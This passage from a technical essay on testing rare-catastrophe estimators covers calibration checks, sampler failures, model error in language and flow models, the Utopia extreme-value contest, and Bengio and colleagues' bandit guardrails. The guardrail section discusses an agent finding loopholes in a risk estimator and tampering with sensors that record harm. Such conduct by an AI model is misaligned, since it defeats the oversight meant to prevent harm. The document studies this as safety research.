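A flat histogram shows only that the method passes for the quantity that the tester ranked. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that a method could ignore the data, return draws from the prior, and still pass for every parameter, because the true value also came from the prior and so its rank among the draws is uniform. They recommend also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the probability of the simulated data under each hypothesis. The true hypothesis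 will usually fit those data better than random draws from the prior, so the histogram will not be flat.

Ranking each parameter separately can also miss an error in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the plant's pumps and alarm have uncertain failure rates that rise and fall together because the parts came from the same factory batch. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. An inference method that treats the rates as independent can still get each rate's distribution exactly right, so every parameter will pass. But the chance of a flood is the product of the three rates, and its standard deviation on that scale is 0.9, while the method gives 0.52. The method's average for the chance of a flood is then about a quarter of the correct value.

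If the tester ranks the chance of a flood instead, a few hundred simulations would reveal the mistake, because the true value falls outside the method's 95% interval about 26% of the time. A tester who cares about a catastrophe should therefore include its probability among the quantities to rank.

Even this can fail if the dangerous hypotheses are rare. Suppose the prior gives a 0.1% chance to a design fault that causes a flood on 1% of days, and that without the fault the daily chance of a flood is one in a million. With only a few days of logs, the posterior predictive probability is about 11 in a million, and the fault accounts for ten of those 11. A method that discarded the fault would give an estimate 11 times too low. But only about one in 1,000 simulated plants would have the fault, and a single extra count in the histogram would go unnoticed. The tester can avoid this problem by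 raising the fault's prior probability to 50% in both the simulation and the inference. If the method discarded the fault, about half of the true risks would then lie above all of its draws.

### Missing a second failure region

A sampler can also find one way for the catastrophe to happen, estimate its probability precisely, and miss another way that is much more likely. Suppose the flooding plant also has the power cuts described earlier, which raise its daily chance of a flood to 11 in a million. The importance sampler still puts each component out of service half the time but leaves power cuts at their usual rate of one day in 100,000. More than 99% of 700-day runs will contain no power cut. Those runs will produce estimates of about one in a million, give or take 10%.

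The standard warning sign for importance sampling is uneven weights, usually measured by the effective sample size. Here every simulated flood has the same weight, so the effective sample size among floods is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues use the same measure to control their training, but warn that it can stay high while the altered model misses a large part of the event. The missing outputs would have very large weights, but they don't affect the calculation until one appears in the sample.

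Multilevel splitting has its own version of the problem. Breitung (2019), in *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, gives counterexamples to the form of splitting that structural engineers use. In one of them, a structure has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard normal distribution. It fails if x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5. The failure probability is therefore known almost exactly:

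Φ(−4) + Φ(−5) ≈ 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.03 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

About 99% of this comes from x₁. But the sampler is guided by a safety margin, which is the smaller of two numbers:

- for x₁, 0.85 − 0.1x₁ up to x₁ = 3.5, and 4 − x₁ after that
- for x₂, 2.3 − x₂ up to x₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ after that

As x₂ rises, its margin falls quickly at first and then slowly. The margin for x₁ barely changes until the structure is close to failing. Splitting keeps the points with the smallest margins, so it favours the x₂ side early on, although failure on that side is much rarer.

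Suppose the sampler uses 1,000 points and keeps the best 100 in each round. After the second round, an average of only about one of the 100 survivors is on the x₁ side. Even if the points move perfectly between rounds, about 39% of runs have none there. Those runs then reach the failure at x₂ = 5 and give a probability estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low. The usual formula for the error of a splitting estimate, which adds up the sampling error from each round, gives a relative standard error of only about 24%.

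Repeating the run may expose the problem, because the other 61% of runs will give much higher answers. But if the engineer divides the same budget into ten runs of 100 points, each run has a 91% chance of missing the x₁ side. There is still a 39% chance that all ten miss it, and the engineer might then take their agreement as confirmation.

Starting the sampler from several places can help, as can combining several altered worlds, each of which makes a different component fail more often. Both require a rough idea of where the other failures might be. The builder of a test world knows where they are and can add a second route on purpose. If adding the power cut makes floods 11 times as likely and the estimate doesn't change, the sampler has missed that route.

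## Testing models learned from a limited record

In the previous section's language-model tests, every method had the exact network whose rare outputs it had to estimate. In practice, an estimator has to learn its world model from a limited record, and the learned model may be wrong. Researchers have measured this kind of error by training language models on text from a known source, fitting generative models to known distributions, and running a contest with data from an invented country.

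### A language whose sentences have known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can check a language model's estimate of it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language to be learned. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities along a sentence gives the sentence's exact probability in that language. "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, and a longer sentence about fisheries and a financial crisis has a probability of about one in a billion billion.

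They then trained new models on a million sentences from this source. Some were GPT-2 models of various sizes, and one was an LSTM, an older kind of network. To test them, they drew 500,000 fresh sentences and compared the probability that each new model gave a sentence with its true probability:

error = ln(probability under the new model) − ln(true probability)

Both terms are exact, so there is no inference error and the result is pure model error.

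The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. A medium-sized GPT-2 did only slightly better than a small one, even though the source was also a GPT-2, which should have made it relatively easy to copy.

Part of this result was bound to happen. If we draw sentences from the true source, the average error is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Any imperfect model will therefore be too low on average. Overestimates are also limited, because the average ratio of model probability to true probability is at most 1. At most one test sentence in ten can therefore have a probability that is ten times too high or more, while underestimates have no such limit. The more informative findings are that the error grew with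 rarity and persisted with more data, and that the missing probability went to a particular kind of sentence.

To find that missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues altered the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a random token, up to 30 times per sentence, and scored the resulting 15 million strings. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few changes but too high after more. They were also too high for strings of tokens chosen at random. Probability had shifted from rare but well-formed sentences to nonsense.

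### Why more data helped only partly

Within about five passes over a fixed training set, the medium GPT-2 learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly, including the rarest, but its errors on new sentences never reached zero. LeBrun and colleagues then trained models on new sentences throughout, up to 30 million in total. The errors of both the GPT-2 models and the LSTM shrank at first and then levelled off. Models first trained on a large amount of ordinary text, then on the artificial language, showed the same pattern.

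*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) offers a simple reason why progress on rare items might be slow. Suppose a language has many kinds of item, and the i-th most common has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. After m draws, a typical item that has appeared just once has a probability of around 1/m. There are roughly m^(1/α) items about that rare, so their combined probability is roughly

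m^(1/α) × 1/m = m^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1.5, a thousand times more data reduces this combined probability tenfold. If α is 1.1, the same increase reduces it by a little under half. A larger data set covers the items that were rare in the smaller one well, but it also contains new items that appear only once.

Items that have appeared only once indicate how much is still missing from the record. LeBrun and colleagues use the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next item is new as the share of the record made up of items seen once. If a plant's log has 10,000 entries and 20 kinds of fault appear exactly once, the chance that the next entry is a new kind of fault is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. This estimate doesn't show how many of the unseen faults are catastrophic.

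Small errors also multiply over long sequences. If a model gives each token a probability that is 5% too low, the probability of a 100-token sequence comes out about 170 times too low. Rare sentences tend to be long, so this compounding could have explained the whole pattern. LeBrun and colleagues checked by multiplying the average error per token by the length of the sentence, and found that the actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate.

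They also varied how predictable the source was. The models did worse when the source concentrated its probability on fewer sentences. This is a concern for modeling engineered systems, which usually follow their normal routine very closely.

### From rare sentences to rare events

A catastrophe is different from a rare sentence. Almost every sentence is individually very improbable, yet the source produces one every time. A catastrophe is a whole class of histories whose combined probability is tiny. To get the model's error for the class, a tester has to average the ratios and not their logarithms:

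model's probability of the event / true probability = average of (model / truth) over true histories of the event

Suppose the model makes nine out of ten histories that end in the catastrophe ten times too improbable, and the tenth 9.1 times too probable. The average logarithmic error is −1.85, which would correspond to an estimate about six times too low. But the average ratio of the model's probability to the true probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.1, or exactly 1, so the model's probability for the catastrophe is correct, leaving out any probability it gives to impossible histories.

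LeBrun and colleagues' results therefore don't show that language models underestimate rare events in general. A model would probably underestimate the probability of a catastrophe that happens through well-formed but unusual histories, but it could overestimate the probability of one defined loosely enough to include garbled histories.

No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with a recent model, so it isn't known whether the effect persists at today's scale. The closest recent work is *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026). They trained transformers and LSTMs on the output of probabilistic finite automata, which are Markov chains that print a symbol at each step, and measured the error separately for each state.

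One of the chains starts by choosing between two branches. One branch prints a string of a's, and the other a string with an odd number of b's, which is hard for transformers to learn. As the number of odd-b strings in the training data grew, the transformer's error on them levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that level. So for some mechanisms, the type of network can cause extra examples to stop helping.

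Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of measuring how rarity affects error, which is to make a branch rarer and see whether the model gets worse at it. This also changes the average length of the strings and everything else in the data that depends on the branch. They instead kept the chain fixed and sampled data in which the branch appeared an exact number of times. The two methods gave different answers, and in one experiment on many chains with dozens of states, the trend reversed. LeBrun and colleagues' link between rarity and error does not isolate the effect of rarity either, since their rare sentences also differed from common ones in other ways.

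A builder could use the second method on the daily plant by generating logs with exactly 5, 50 or 500 degraded spells. This would show how many spells a log must contain for a model to learn what happens in the degraded state. Like the scripted starts in Crafter-OO, these logs wouldn't test the model's estimate of how often degraded spells begin.

### Smooth functions and heavy tails

Some models are bad at rare events because of how they generate data. Many image and simulation models start with random noise from a Gaussian (normal) distribution and use a neural network to turn each draw into a realistic output. The network is usually a Lipschitz function, meaning its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. This limit makes training stable but restricts how extreme the outputs can be.

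Take a single noise value z and a function T. If the slope of T never exceeds L, then for positive z

T(z) ≤ T(0) + L·z

An output above x therefore requires noise above (x − T(0))/L. With Gaussian noise, the probability of this falls roughly like e^(−x²/2L²). In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls much more slowly. If an accident's size exceeds x with probability 1/x², for example, a tenfold increase in size makes accidents only 100 times rarer. So for any fixed L, the model will underestimate the probability of sufficiently large accidents.

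The table shows how steep the function would have to be in this example. Each row gives a probability and the accident size and noise value that are each exceeded with that probability. The last two columns give the required average slope between the previous row and this one, first for the size itself and then for its natural logarithm.

| Probability | Accident size | Gaussian noise | Slope needed for size | Slope needed for ln(size) |
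|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2.33 | – | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.72 | 65 | 1.7 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 4.75 | 870 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 5.61 | 10,500 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 | 6.36 | 120,000 | 3.1 |

A large network could have a slope of 870 or more, so the limit doesn't by itself rule out a correct answer at one in a million. But a record of 10,000 accidents contains only about one above size 100, so nothing in the data would raise the slope beyond that size. If a model were perfect up to size 100 and then continued in a straight line at the slope it had there, it would put the chance of an accident above size 1,000 at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The true chance is one in a million.

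In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved in general, including for outputs with many dimensions, that a Lipschitz function can't turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed distribution. They also tested this on normalizing flows, which are generative models built from invertible steps. They drew 10,000 samples from the target, a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails.

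They measured tail weight with a coefficient that is higher for heavier tails. It was 0.81 for the target, 0.15 for the Gaussian noise, and still 0.15 for the trained flow. In theory, the coefficient should be 0.5 for this target and zero for a Gaussian, so the measured values are useful only for comparing the tails. Adding layers didn't help. But the flow's average log-likelihood on test data, the usual measure of fit, differed from the true distribution's by only 0.13, because almost all the test points lay in the middle of the distribution.

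When Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and fitted the heaviness of its tails during training, the coefficient rose to 0.80. They changed nothing else about the model, so the earlier failure must have come from the Gaussian noise.

### Recent heavy-tailed models

Another solution, suggested by the last column of the table, is to train on the logarithm of the data and convert back afterwards. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) does this with flow matching, a method that learns to move noise gradually towards the data. It uses the transformation sign(x)·ln(1 + |x|), which also works for negative numbers. In the accident example, a model that continued in a straight line on the logarithmic scale beyond the one-in-10,000 level would put the chance of an accident above size 1,000 at about 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is half the true value, but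 much closer to it than 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The slope needs to keep rising even on this scale, so the model would still eventually make extreme accidents too rare.

Pachebat tested the method on 144 known distributions with 10 to 100 dimensions. In each, 70% of the variables had heavy tails and the rest were Gaussian. The models learned each distribution from 10,000 samples. On one measure, the average size of the worst 1% of outcomes, the new method's typical error was 20% to 27%, compared with 42% to 88% for three earlier methods designed for heavy tails.

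According to the abstract, the new method had no severe divergences in 2,880 runs. A severe divergence seems to mean an error above 1,000 on a measure of overall distance from the truth. Pachebat labels an error above 1 a catastrophic failure, and by that standard the method failed in up to 14% of runs with the heaviest tails. One of the older methods failed in only 8% of runs in that setting, although it did far worse with more dimensions.

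These tests also don't cover probabilities anywhere near as small as one in a million. The most extreme level Pachebat scores is exceeded once in 1,000 draws. Suppose the true chance of exceeding x is x⁻², and a model has learned x⁻²·². At the true one-in-1,000 level, the model's probability is too low by a factor of two, which a tester might accept. At one in a million it is too low by a factor of four, and at one in a billion by a factor of eight.

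Heavier-tailed noise helps a model only if the tails are of the right kind. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) notes that people rarely know the right kind in advance, and that a method built for one family of distributions may be misspecified for another. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) questions whether the noise needs to change at all, and suggests that it may be enough to adapt how the model is trained and where generation starts. A builder could test this by including worlds with light, moderate and heavy tails without giving the estimator the tail type of each world.

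### The Utopia contest

Extreme value analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with events beyond the range of the data. In 2023, the organizers of a conference on the subject ran a contest using an invented country called Utopia. *EVA (2023) Conference Data Challenge*, by Rohrbeck, Simpson and Tawn, describes how the organizers built Utopia and how the seven teams did. The organizers gave the teams records of an unnamed environmental variable and told them that knowledge of Earth's climate didn't apply.

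A Utopian year has 300 days. The capital, Amaurot, had 70 years of daily records, along with the season, wind speed, wind direction, an atmospheric index and four unnamed variables. About 12% of its entries were missing a value. The island of Coputopia had 70 years of records for three towns, and the island of Utopula had 50 years for 50 sites. For both islands, the organizers gave the teams the exact distribution at each site, so the teams only had to learn how the sites depended on one another.

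The first task was to estimate, for 100 different sets of conditions in Amaurot, the level that the variable exceeds with probability one in 10,000. Teams also had to give a 50% confidence interval for each level. The table shows the other three tasks and how many such days we would expect in the record.

| Task | Quantity to estimate | True value | Expected days in record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Level exceeded once in 200 years in Amaurot | 196.6 | 0.35 |
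| 3 | Chance that all three towns exceed 6 on one day | 5.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 |
| 3 | Chance that two towns exceed 7 while the third is below its median | 2.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| 4 | Chance that 25 sites exceed their yearly level and 25 their monthly level | 8.4 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | Chance that all 50 sites exceed their yearly level | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ |

The second and third tasks therefore went only slightly beyond what the record covered. The answer to the third depended heavily on how the towns were linked. The chance of all three exceeding 6 would have been 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ if the towns had been independent and 2.5 × 10⁻³ if they had always moved together.

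### What the organizers hid

In Amaurot, each day's value came from a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard choice for modelling values above a high threshold. Its scale depended on wind speed and two of the unnamed variables. Below a threshold that varied with season and wind direction, the program randomly discarded some values, so the lower part of the data followed a more complicated pattern. Above 112, the generalized Pareto formula was exactly right for any given set of conditions.

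For the three towns, the program combined several hidden sources by taking the largest value at each town. Some sources affected two towns and others all three, and the atmospheric index changed how strongly some sources linked the towns. For the 50 sites, the organizers made five hidden clusters and shuffled the order of the sites. They also varied the strength of the links from day to day, because they had used similar models in their published research and didn't want the teams to recognize the models.

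Rohrbeck and colleagues computed the true values by simulation. The 200-year level came from 50 million simulated days, of which about 830 exceeded it. The two probabilities for the towns came from 420 million days, which would contain about 22,600 and 12,500 of the events, so their standard errors are below 1%. The third digit of each probability is therefore uncertain, but both are easily precise enough to rank the teams. Counting was not feasible for the 50 sites, so the organizers simulated only the hidden variables that linked the clusters, calculated each cluster's probability for those values, multiplied the clusters' probabilities together, and averaged the products.

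The program also mistakenly left out a step that should have randomized the order of the wind data, so the wind changed over time in a way the organizers hadn't intended. They told the teams to ignore the change. If they hadn't noticed it, a team that carefully modelled the wind might have extrapolated a trend that wasn't meant to be there.

### How the seven teams did

The table shows how many of each team's 100 intervals contained the true level in the first task, followed by the team's rank in each task and its overall points. Well-calibrated 50% intervals would contain the true level about 50 times.

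| Team | Intervals containing the truth | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yalla | 36 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| SHSmultiscale | 41 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 31 |
| genEVA | 30 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 31 |
| Yahabe | 36 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Uniofbathtopia | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 28 |
| Lancopula Utopiversity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Wee Extremes | 64 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

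Each task had a different winner, and the winner of the first task came last in the third, and vice versa. A contest with only one task would have been very misleading about which methods to trust.

All seven teams began the first task with the generalized Pareto distribution, which was correct for the extremes. Their results differed because they chose thresholds, selected variables and calculated uncertainty in different ways. Uniofbathtopia grouped similar conditions and gave each group a shared estimate, which left too little variation between conditions. GenEVA had the best-centred estimates, but its intervals were too narrow. GenEVA and Lancopula Utopiversity both calculated their intervals partly by simulating from their own fitted models, which works well only if the fitted model is nearly correct. Three other teams resampled the data and generally got wider intervals. Only the two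 top-ranked teams used scoring rules to choose and check their models.

For the 200-year level, the organizers used a loss that penalized underestimates more heavily. Errors of up to 1% carried no penalty, and each unit beyond that added 0.9 if the estimate was too low or 0.1 if it was too high. With a true level of 196.6, an estimate that was 10 too low would lose about 7.2 points, and one that was 10 too high about 0.8. All seven final estimates were too high. This doesn't necessarily indicate bias, because a team minimizes its expected loss by reporting a level that it thinks is about 90% likely to be too high. At that level, raising the estimate slightly would add as much expected loss from overestimation as it would remove from underestimation.

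The top four teams were very close on this task. Six of the seven teams modelled the variable's overall distribution directly, without using the wind or the other conditions. Yahabe instead built on its model from the first task, as Rohrbeck and colleagues would have done. They argue that ignoring the conditions makes the estimate depend heavily on which extremes happened to occur in the record. But genEVA and Yalla used the simpler approach and did better than Yahabe, and a single record is not enough to show which approach is better in general.

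### Joint probabilities

Almost every team underestimated both probabilities for the three towns. Uniofbathtopia won with a model in which a few shared sources produce the extremes. The organizers happened to have generated the data in a similar way. Yalla, Yahabe and SHSmultiscale all used the same well-known method for modelling what happens at other sites when one site is extreme. They came second, sixth and seventh, so a team's method was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

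In the task with 50 sites, nearly all of the teams found the five clusters. They then multiplied the five clusters' probabilities as if the clusters were independent, which was slightly wrong. A probability near 10⁻²² could hardly be estimated from 15,000 days of data any other way. If the five clusters contributed equally, each would have a probability of about four in 100,000, which is only slightly too low to estimate directly from the record. But errors also multiply, so if each cluster's probability were three times too low, the product would be 243 times too low.

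Rohrbeck and colleagues describe performance on this task as very good because the teams' estimates, taken together, centred on the truth on a logarithmic scale. However, the individual estimates had to be plotted on a scale running from about 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. A guardrail would rely on one estimator, so the accuracy of the middle of seven estimates doesn't show how accurate the guardrail would be.

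These two tasks were scored with the divergence of the logarithmic score, which penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, to an absurd degree when probabilities are near 10⁻²². When the true probability is 8.4 × 10⁻²³, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is about 12,000 times too high and an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is nearly a billion billion times too low, yet the first gets a penalty about 300 times larger. So the contest penalized teams for understating the danger in the second task, but penalized them much less for it in the third and fourth.

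### Separating the sources of error

The language-model experiment isolated model error, because LeBrun and colleagues could calculate the exact probability each trained model assigned to a sentence. Jaini and colleagues isolated one cause of that error by changing the noise while keeping the target and the rest of the model the same. The Utopia contest tested complete estimators, including the judgement of the people who built them. All seven teams had the same data, so the spread between their answers came from their choices. In all three cases the researchers had created the source of the data themselves, unlike in tests of weather models on real extremes withheld from training.

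The organizers scored only final answers, so a team's model error and inference error could have partly cancelled, as they did in the flooding plant. The organizers could have separated the two errors by asking each team for a program that simulated its fitted model. For the three towns, ten million simulated days from a correct model would include about 540 on which all three exceeded 6, enough to measure that probability to within about 4%. Comparing the probability simulated from a team's model with the team's submitted answer would give its inference error, and comparing it with the true probability, 5.38 × 10⁻⁵, would give its model error.

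## Testing the estimator while an agent acts on its answers

Every test so far ended when the estimator gave its answer. A guardrail's estimates, however, determine which actions the agent can choose next. The harm therefore depends on the errors for the actions the agent picks, which can be much worse than the average error.

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions, each with a true one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance is above one in a million. The guardrail should block all of them. Suppose also that the estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of about a factor of three. About 23 of the 1,000 estimates will then be at least ten times too low, and the guardrail will allow those actions. It will judge 97.7% of the actions correctly, but every action the agent takes will be ten times riskier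 than the threshold permits.

This happens even if the agent picks at random from the allowed actions. An agent that searches for profit can do more damage. Suppose the estimator is exactly right about 9,999 actions out of 10,000, but gives the remaining action a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 10%. The average logarithmic error is only about 0.001. If that action is the most profitable, the agent will take it at every step and will probably cause the catastrophe within seven steps.

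### The exploding bandit

A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit that explodes when the reward is too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. They released a first version in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues published a revised one at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Each episode goes as follows:

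1. The program gives each of the ten arms a random list of ten features, each 0 or 1. The agent can see these lists.
2. The program also draws a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where its own list and the hidden list both have a 1.
3. At each step, the agent picks an arm and receives its mean reward plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.
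4. If the reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail blocks every arm.

There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and each is a theory about how the bandit works. The agent starts by giving every theory equal probability and updates these probabilities after every reward. It picks arms with some randomness, favoring those with a high expected reward.

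In the revised version, E is an estimate of the best arm's expected mean reward, which averages about 4.1 over random draws. The table shows how the risk depends on an arm's mean reward when E is 4.1.

| Mean reward | Share of arms | Chance of explosion per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 1 | 19% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 28% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 15% | 46% |
| 5 or more | 8% | 82% or more |

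A randomly chosen arm explodes on about 17% of pulls, so harm is common in this world. The estimator also has the advantage that the true theory is always among the 1,024 it considers. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the simulations as toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be exact, so there is no inference error. Any error in the posterior comes from the estimator having seen only a few rewards.

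### Four guardrails

Each guardrail blocks an arm if its estimate of the chance of explosion is above a threshold C. They differ in how they calculate the estimate. Suppose that four theories remain and make these predictions about one arm:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 5% |
| D | 2% | 50% |

The "cheating" guardrail uses the true theory's prediction. No real guardrail could do this, but it shows how well a guardrail with no estimation error would perform at each threshold.

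The posterior predictive guardrail uses the weighted average of the predictions, which is 1.8% here.

The product guardrail is the cautious verifier described earlier. Theory D has the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, so the estimate is 50%. The proof behind this guardrail requires independent observations and distinct theories. In the bandit, however, the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards, and two hidden lists may imply the same rewards for all ten arms.

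The set-based guardrail doesn't need those assumptions. It ranks the theories by posterior probability, keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it, and uses the highest prediction among those it keeps. With α = 0.05, it keeps theory C, which holds 8/98 of that combined probability, and drops theory D, which holds 2/100, so its estimate is 5%. With α = 0.01, it would also keep theory D and its estimate would be 50%, and with α = 0.5, it would keep only theory A and its estimate would be 0.1%.

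### When the bound says something

The set-based guardrail can't underestimate the harm while the true theory is in its set. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how often the true theory drops out. If the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability doesn't increase on average from one step to the next. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, just as a gambler with no edge has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one pound into 20. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one-twentieth of its prior.

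In general, with P for the true theory's prior probability,

chance that the estimate is never below the true risk ≥ 1 − α/P

In the bandit, P is 1/1,024, so the right-hand side is 1 − 1,024α. With α = 0.01 this is −9.24, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. The bound is informative only if α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. The guardrail must then keep theories with a posterior probability of about one in 20,000, and a set that wide will often contain a theory that predicts an explosion.

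Adding one more feature to the lists would double the number of theories and halve the α needed for the same confidence. With 20 features there would be about a million theories, and α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

### What happened to the agent

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared explosions and rewards at several values of C. The table summarizes the results.

| Guardrail | At low thresholds | At higher thresholds, up to 0.1 |
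|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no explosions | Many explosions at 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | No explosions | Frequent explosions, generally less reward than cheating |
| Set-based, α near 1 | Rarely blocks, frequent explosions | At 0.1, explosions come early enough to reduce the reward |
| Set-based, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, little reward | Much the same |
| Product | Similar to set-based with low α | Similar to set-based with low α |

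With intermediate values of α, the set-based guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. In this test, the settings with a meaningful proven guarantee made the guardrail so cautious that the agent was nearly useless.

The cheating guardrail's estimates are perfect, so the explosions at a threshold of 0.1 happen because the threshold is too high. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A threshold of 0.01 would still allow a 22% chance per episode. To keep the chance for the whole episode at 1%, the threshold has to be about 0.0004.

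The 93% is an upper bound, because most allowed arms are safer than the threshold requires. In the 2024 version, Bengio and colleagues set E to the best arm's mean reward in that episode. The best arm therefore had a 50% chance of exploding on each pull, an arm with a mean reward one unit lower had a 16% chance, and an arm two units lower had a 2.3% chance. A perfect guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow only arms at least two units below the best, so the chance of an explosion over 25 steps would be at most about 44%.

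They also checked how often the set-based estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that picked arms uniformly and kept going after explosions. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the bound guarantees, but the good average came from the less dangerous arms. For arms whose true risk was about 50%, the estimate was usually too low. In this bandit the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous, so an agent that seeks reward is drawn to the arms where these estimates are worst.

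The bandit is still an easy test in one respect, because the agent and the guardrail share the same posterior. If the guardrail underestimates an arm's risk because it underestimates the reward, the agent is also less likely to choose that arm. A real agent might have more information than the guardrail and learn which dangerous actions the guardrail fails to block. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't found loopholes in the risk estimator.

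They also discuss an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only what the sensors record as harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the sensors work, so data collected during that time can't favour the first. With a small enough α, the set-based guardrail will probably keep both theories, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. The bandit experiment didn't test this because the bandit has no sensors to tamper with.

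### A cart and a missing wall

Aguilar Martín studied an agent that plans with a wrong model in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, a preprint from August 2026. In the preprint's simplest world, a cart moves along a line for 80 steps, starting near zero. It earns a small reward for each step it spends on the far left and a larger one for each step on the far right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger reward. If a step would take the cart to the wall or past it, the cart stops at the wall.

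A planner controls the cart by simulating about 200 sequences of pushes with a model of the cart. It makes the first push of the best sequence, then plans again. With the true model, it steers the cart left and collects the small reward. With a model that leaves out the wall but is otherwise exact, it steers the cart right, toward the larger reward, and hits the wall. The model still predicts that the next push will carry the cart through, so the planner keeps pushing until the episode ends.

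A passive check compares the model's predictions with every step of 40 random runs and accepts the model only if they all match. The chance that this check misses the wall comes from the formula for a mechanism that appears in no record.

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Reward with true model | Reward without the wall in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
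| 2 | 32% | 1 in 4 million | 17.77 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

The planner with the wrong model hit the wall in every episode, wherever the wall was placed. Moving the wall further away made the mistake much harder to detect but hardly reduced the damage. In a longer test of 100 episodes with the wall at 8, planning with the wrong model lost an average of 17.72 in reward per episode (the regret), which is nearly everything the planner could earn with the true model.

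Random pushes earned slightly more on average than the planner with the wrong model. But that average depends on a few lucky runs that reached the left side, and the planner did better in 86 of the 100 episodes. Aguilar Martín therefore bases the argument on regret rather than on the comparison with random play.

Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem. One sample that did include the wall had four contacts with it in 3,200 steps, so a model without the wall would still predict 99.9% of those steps correctly.

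### Which errors the planner exploits

Aguilar Martín also gave the planner models with other mistakes. In the table, the loss is the regret divided by how much better planning with the true model does than making random pushes. A loss of 1 means the planner did no better than random.

| Mistake in the model | Random runs that reveal it | Accepted by the 40-run check | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag 3% too high | 0.01% | 99.7% | 0 |
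| Drag twice as high as it should be | 100% | 0 of 300 checks | 0 |
| Small smooth slowdown left out | 18% | 0 of 300 checks | 0 |
| Wall at 4 left out | 14% | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| Wall at 8 left out | 1.0% | 67% | 1.03 |

A tester who ranked these two models by average accuracy would prefer the one that made the planner lose everything. That model left out the wall at 8 but was still right in 99% of random runs. The model with doubled drag was wrong in every run, but the planner still went left and lost nothing.

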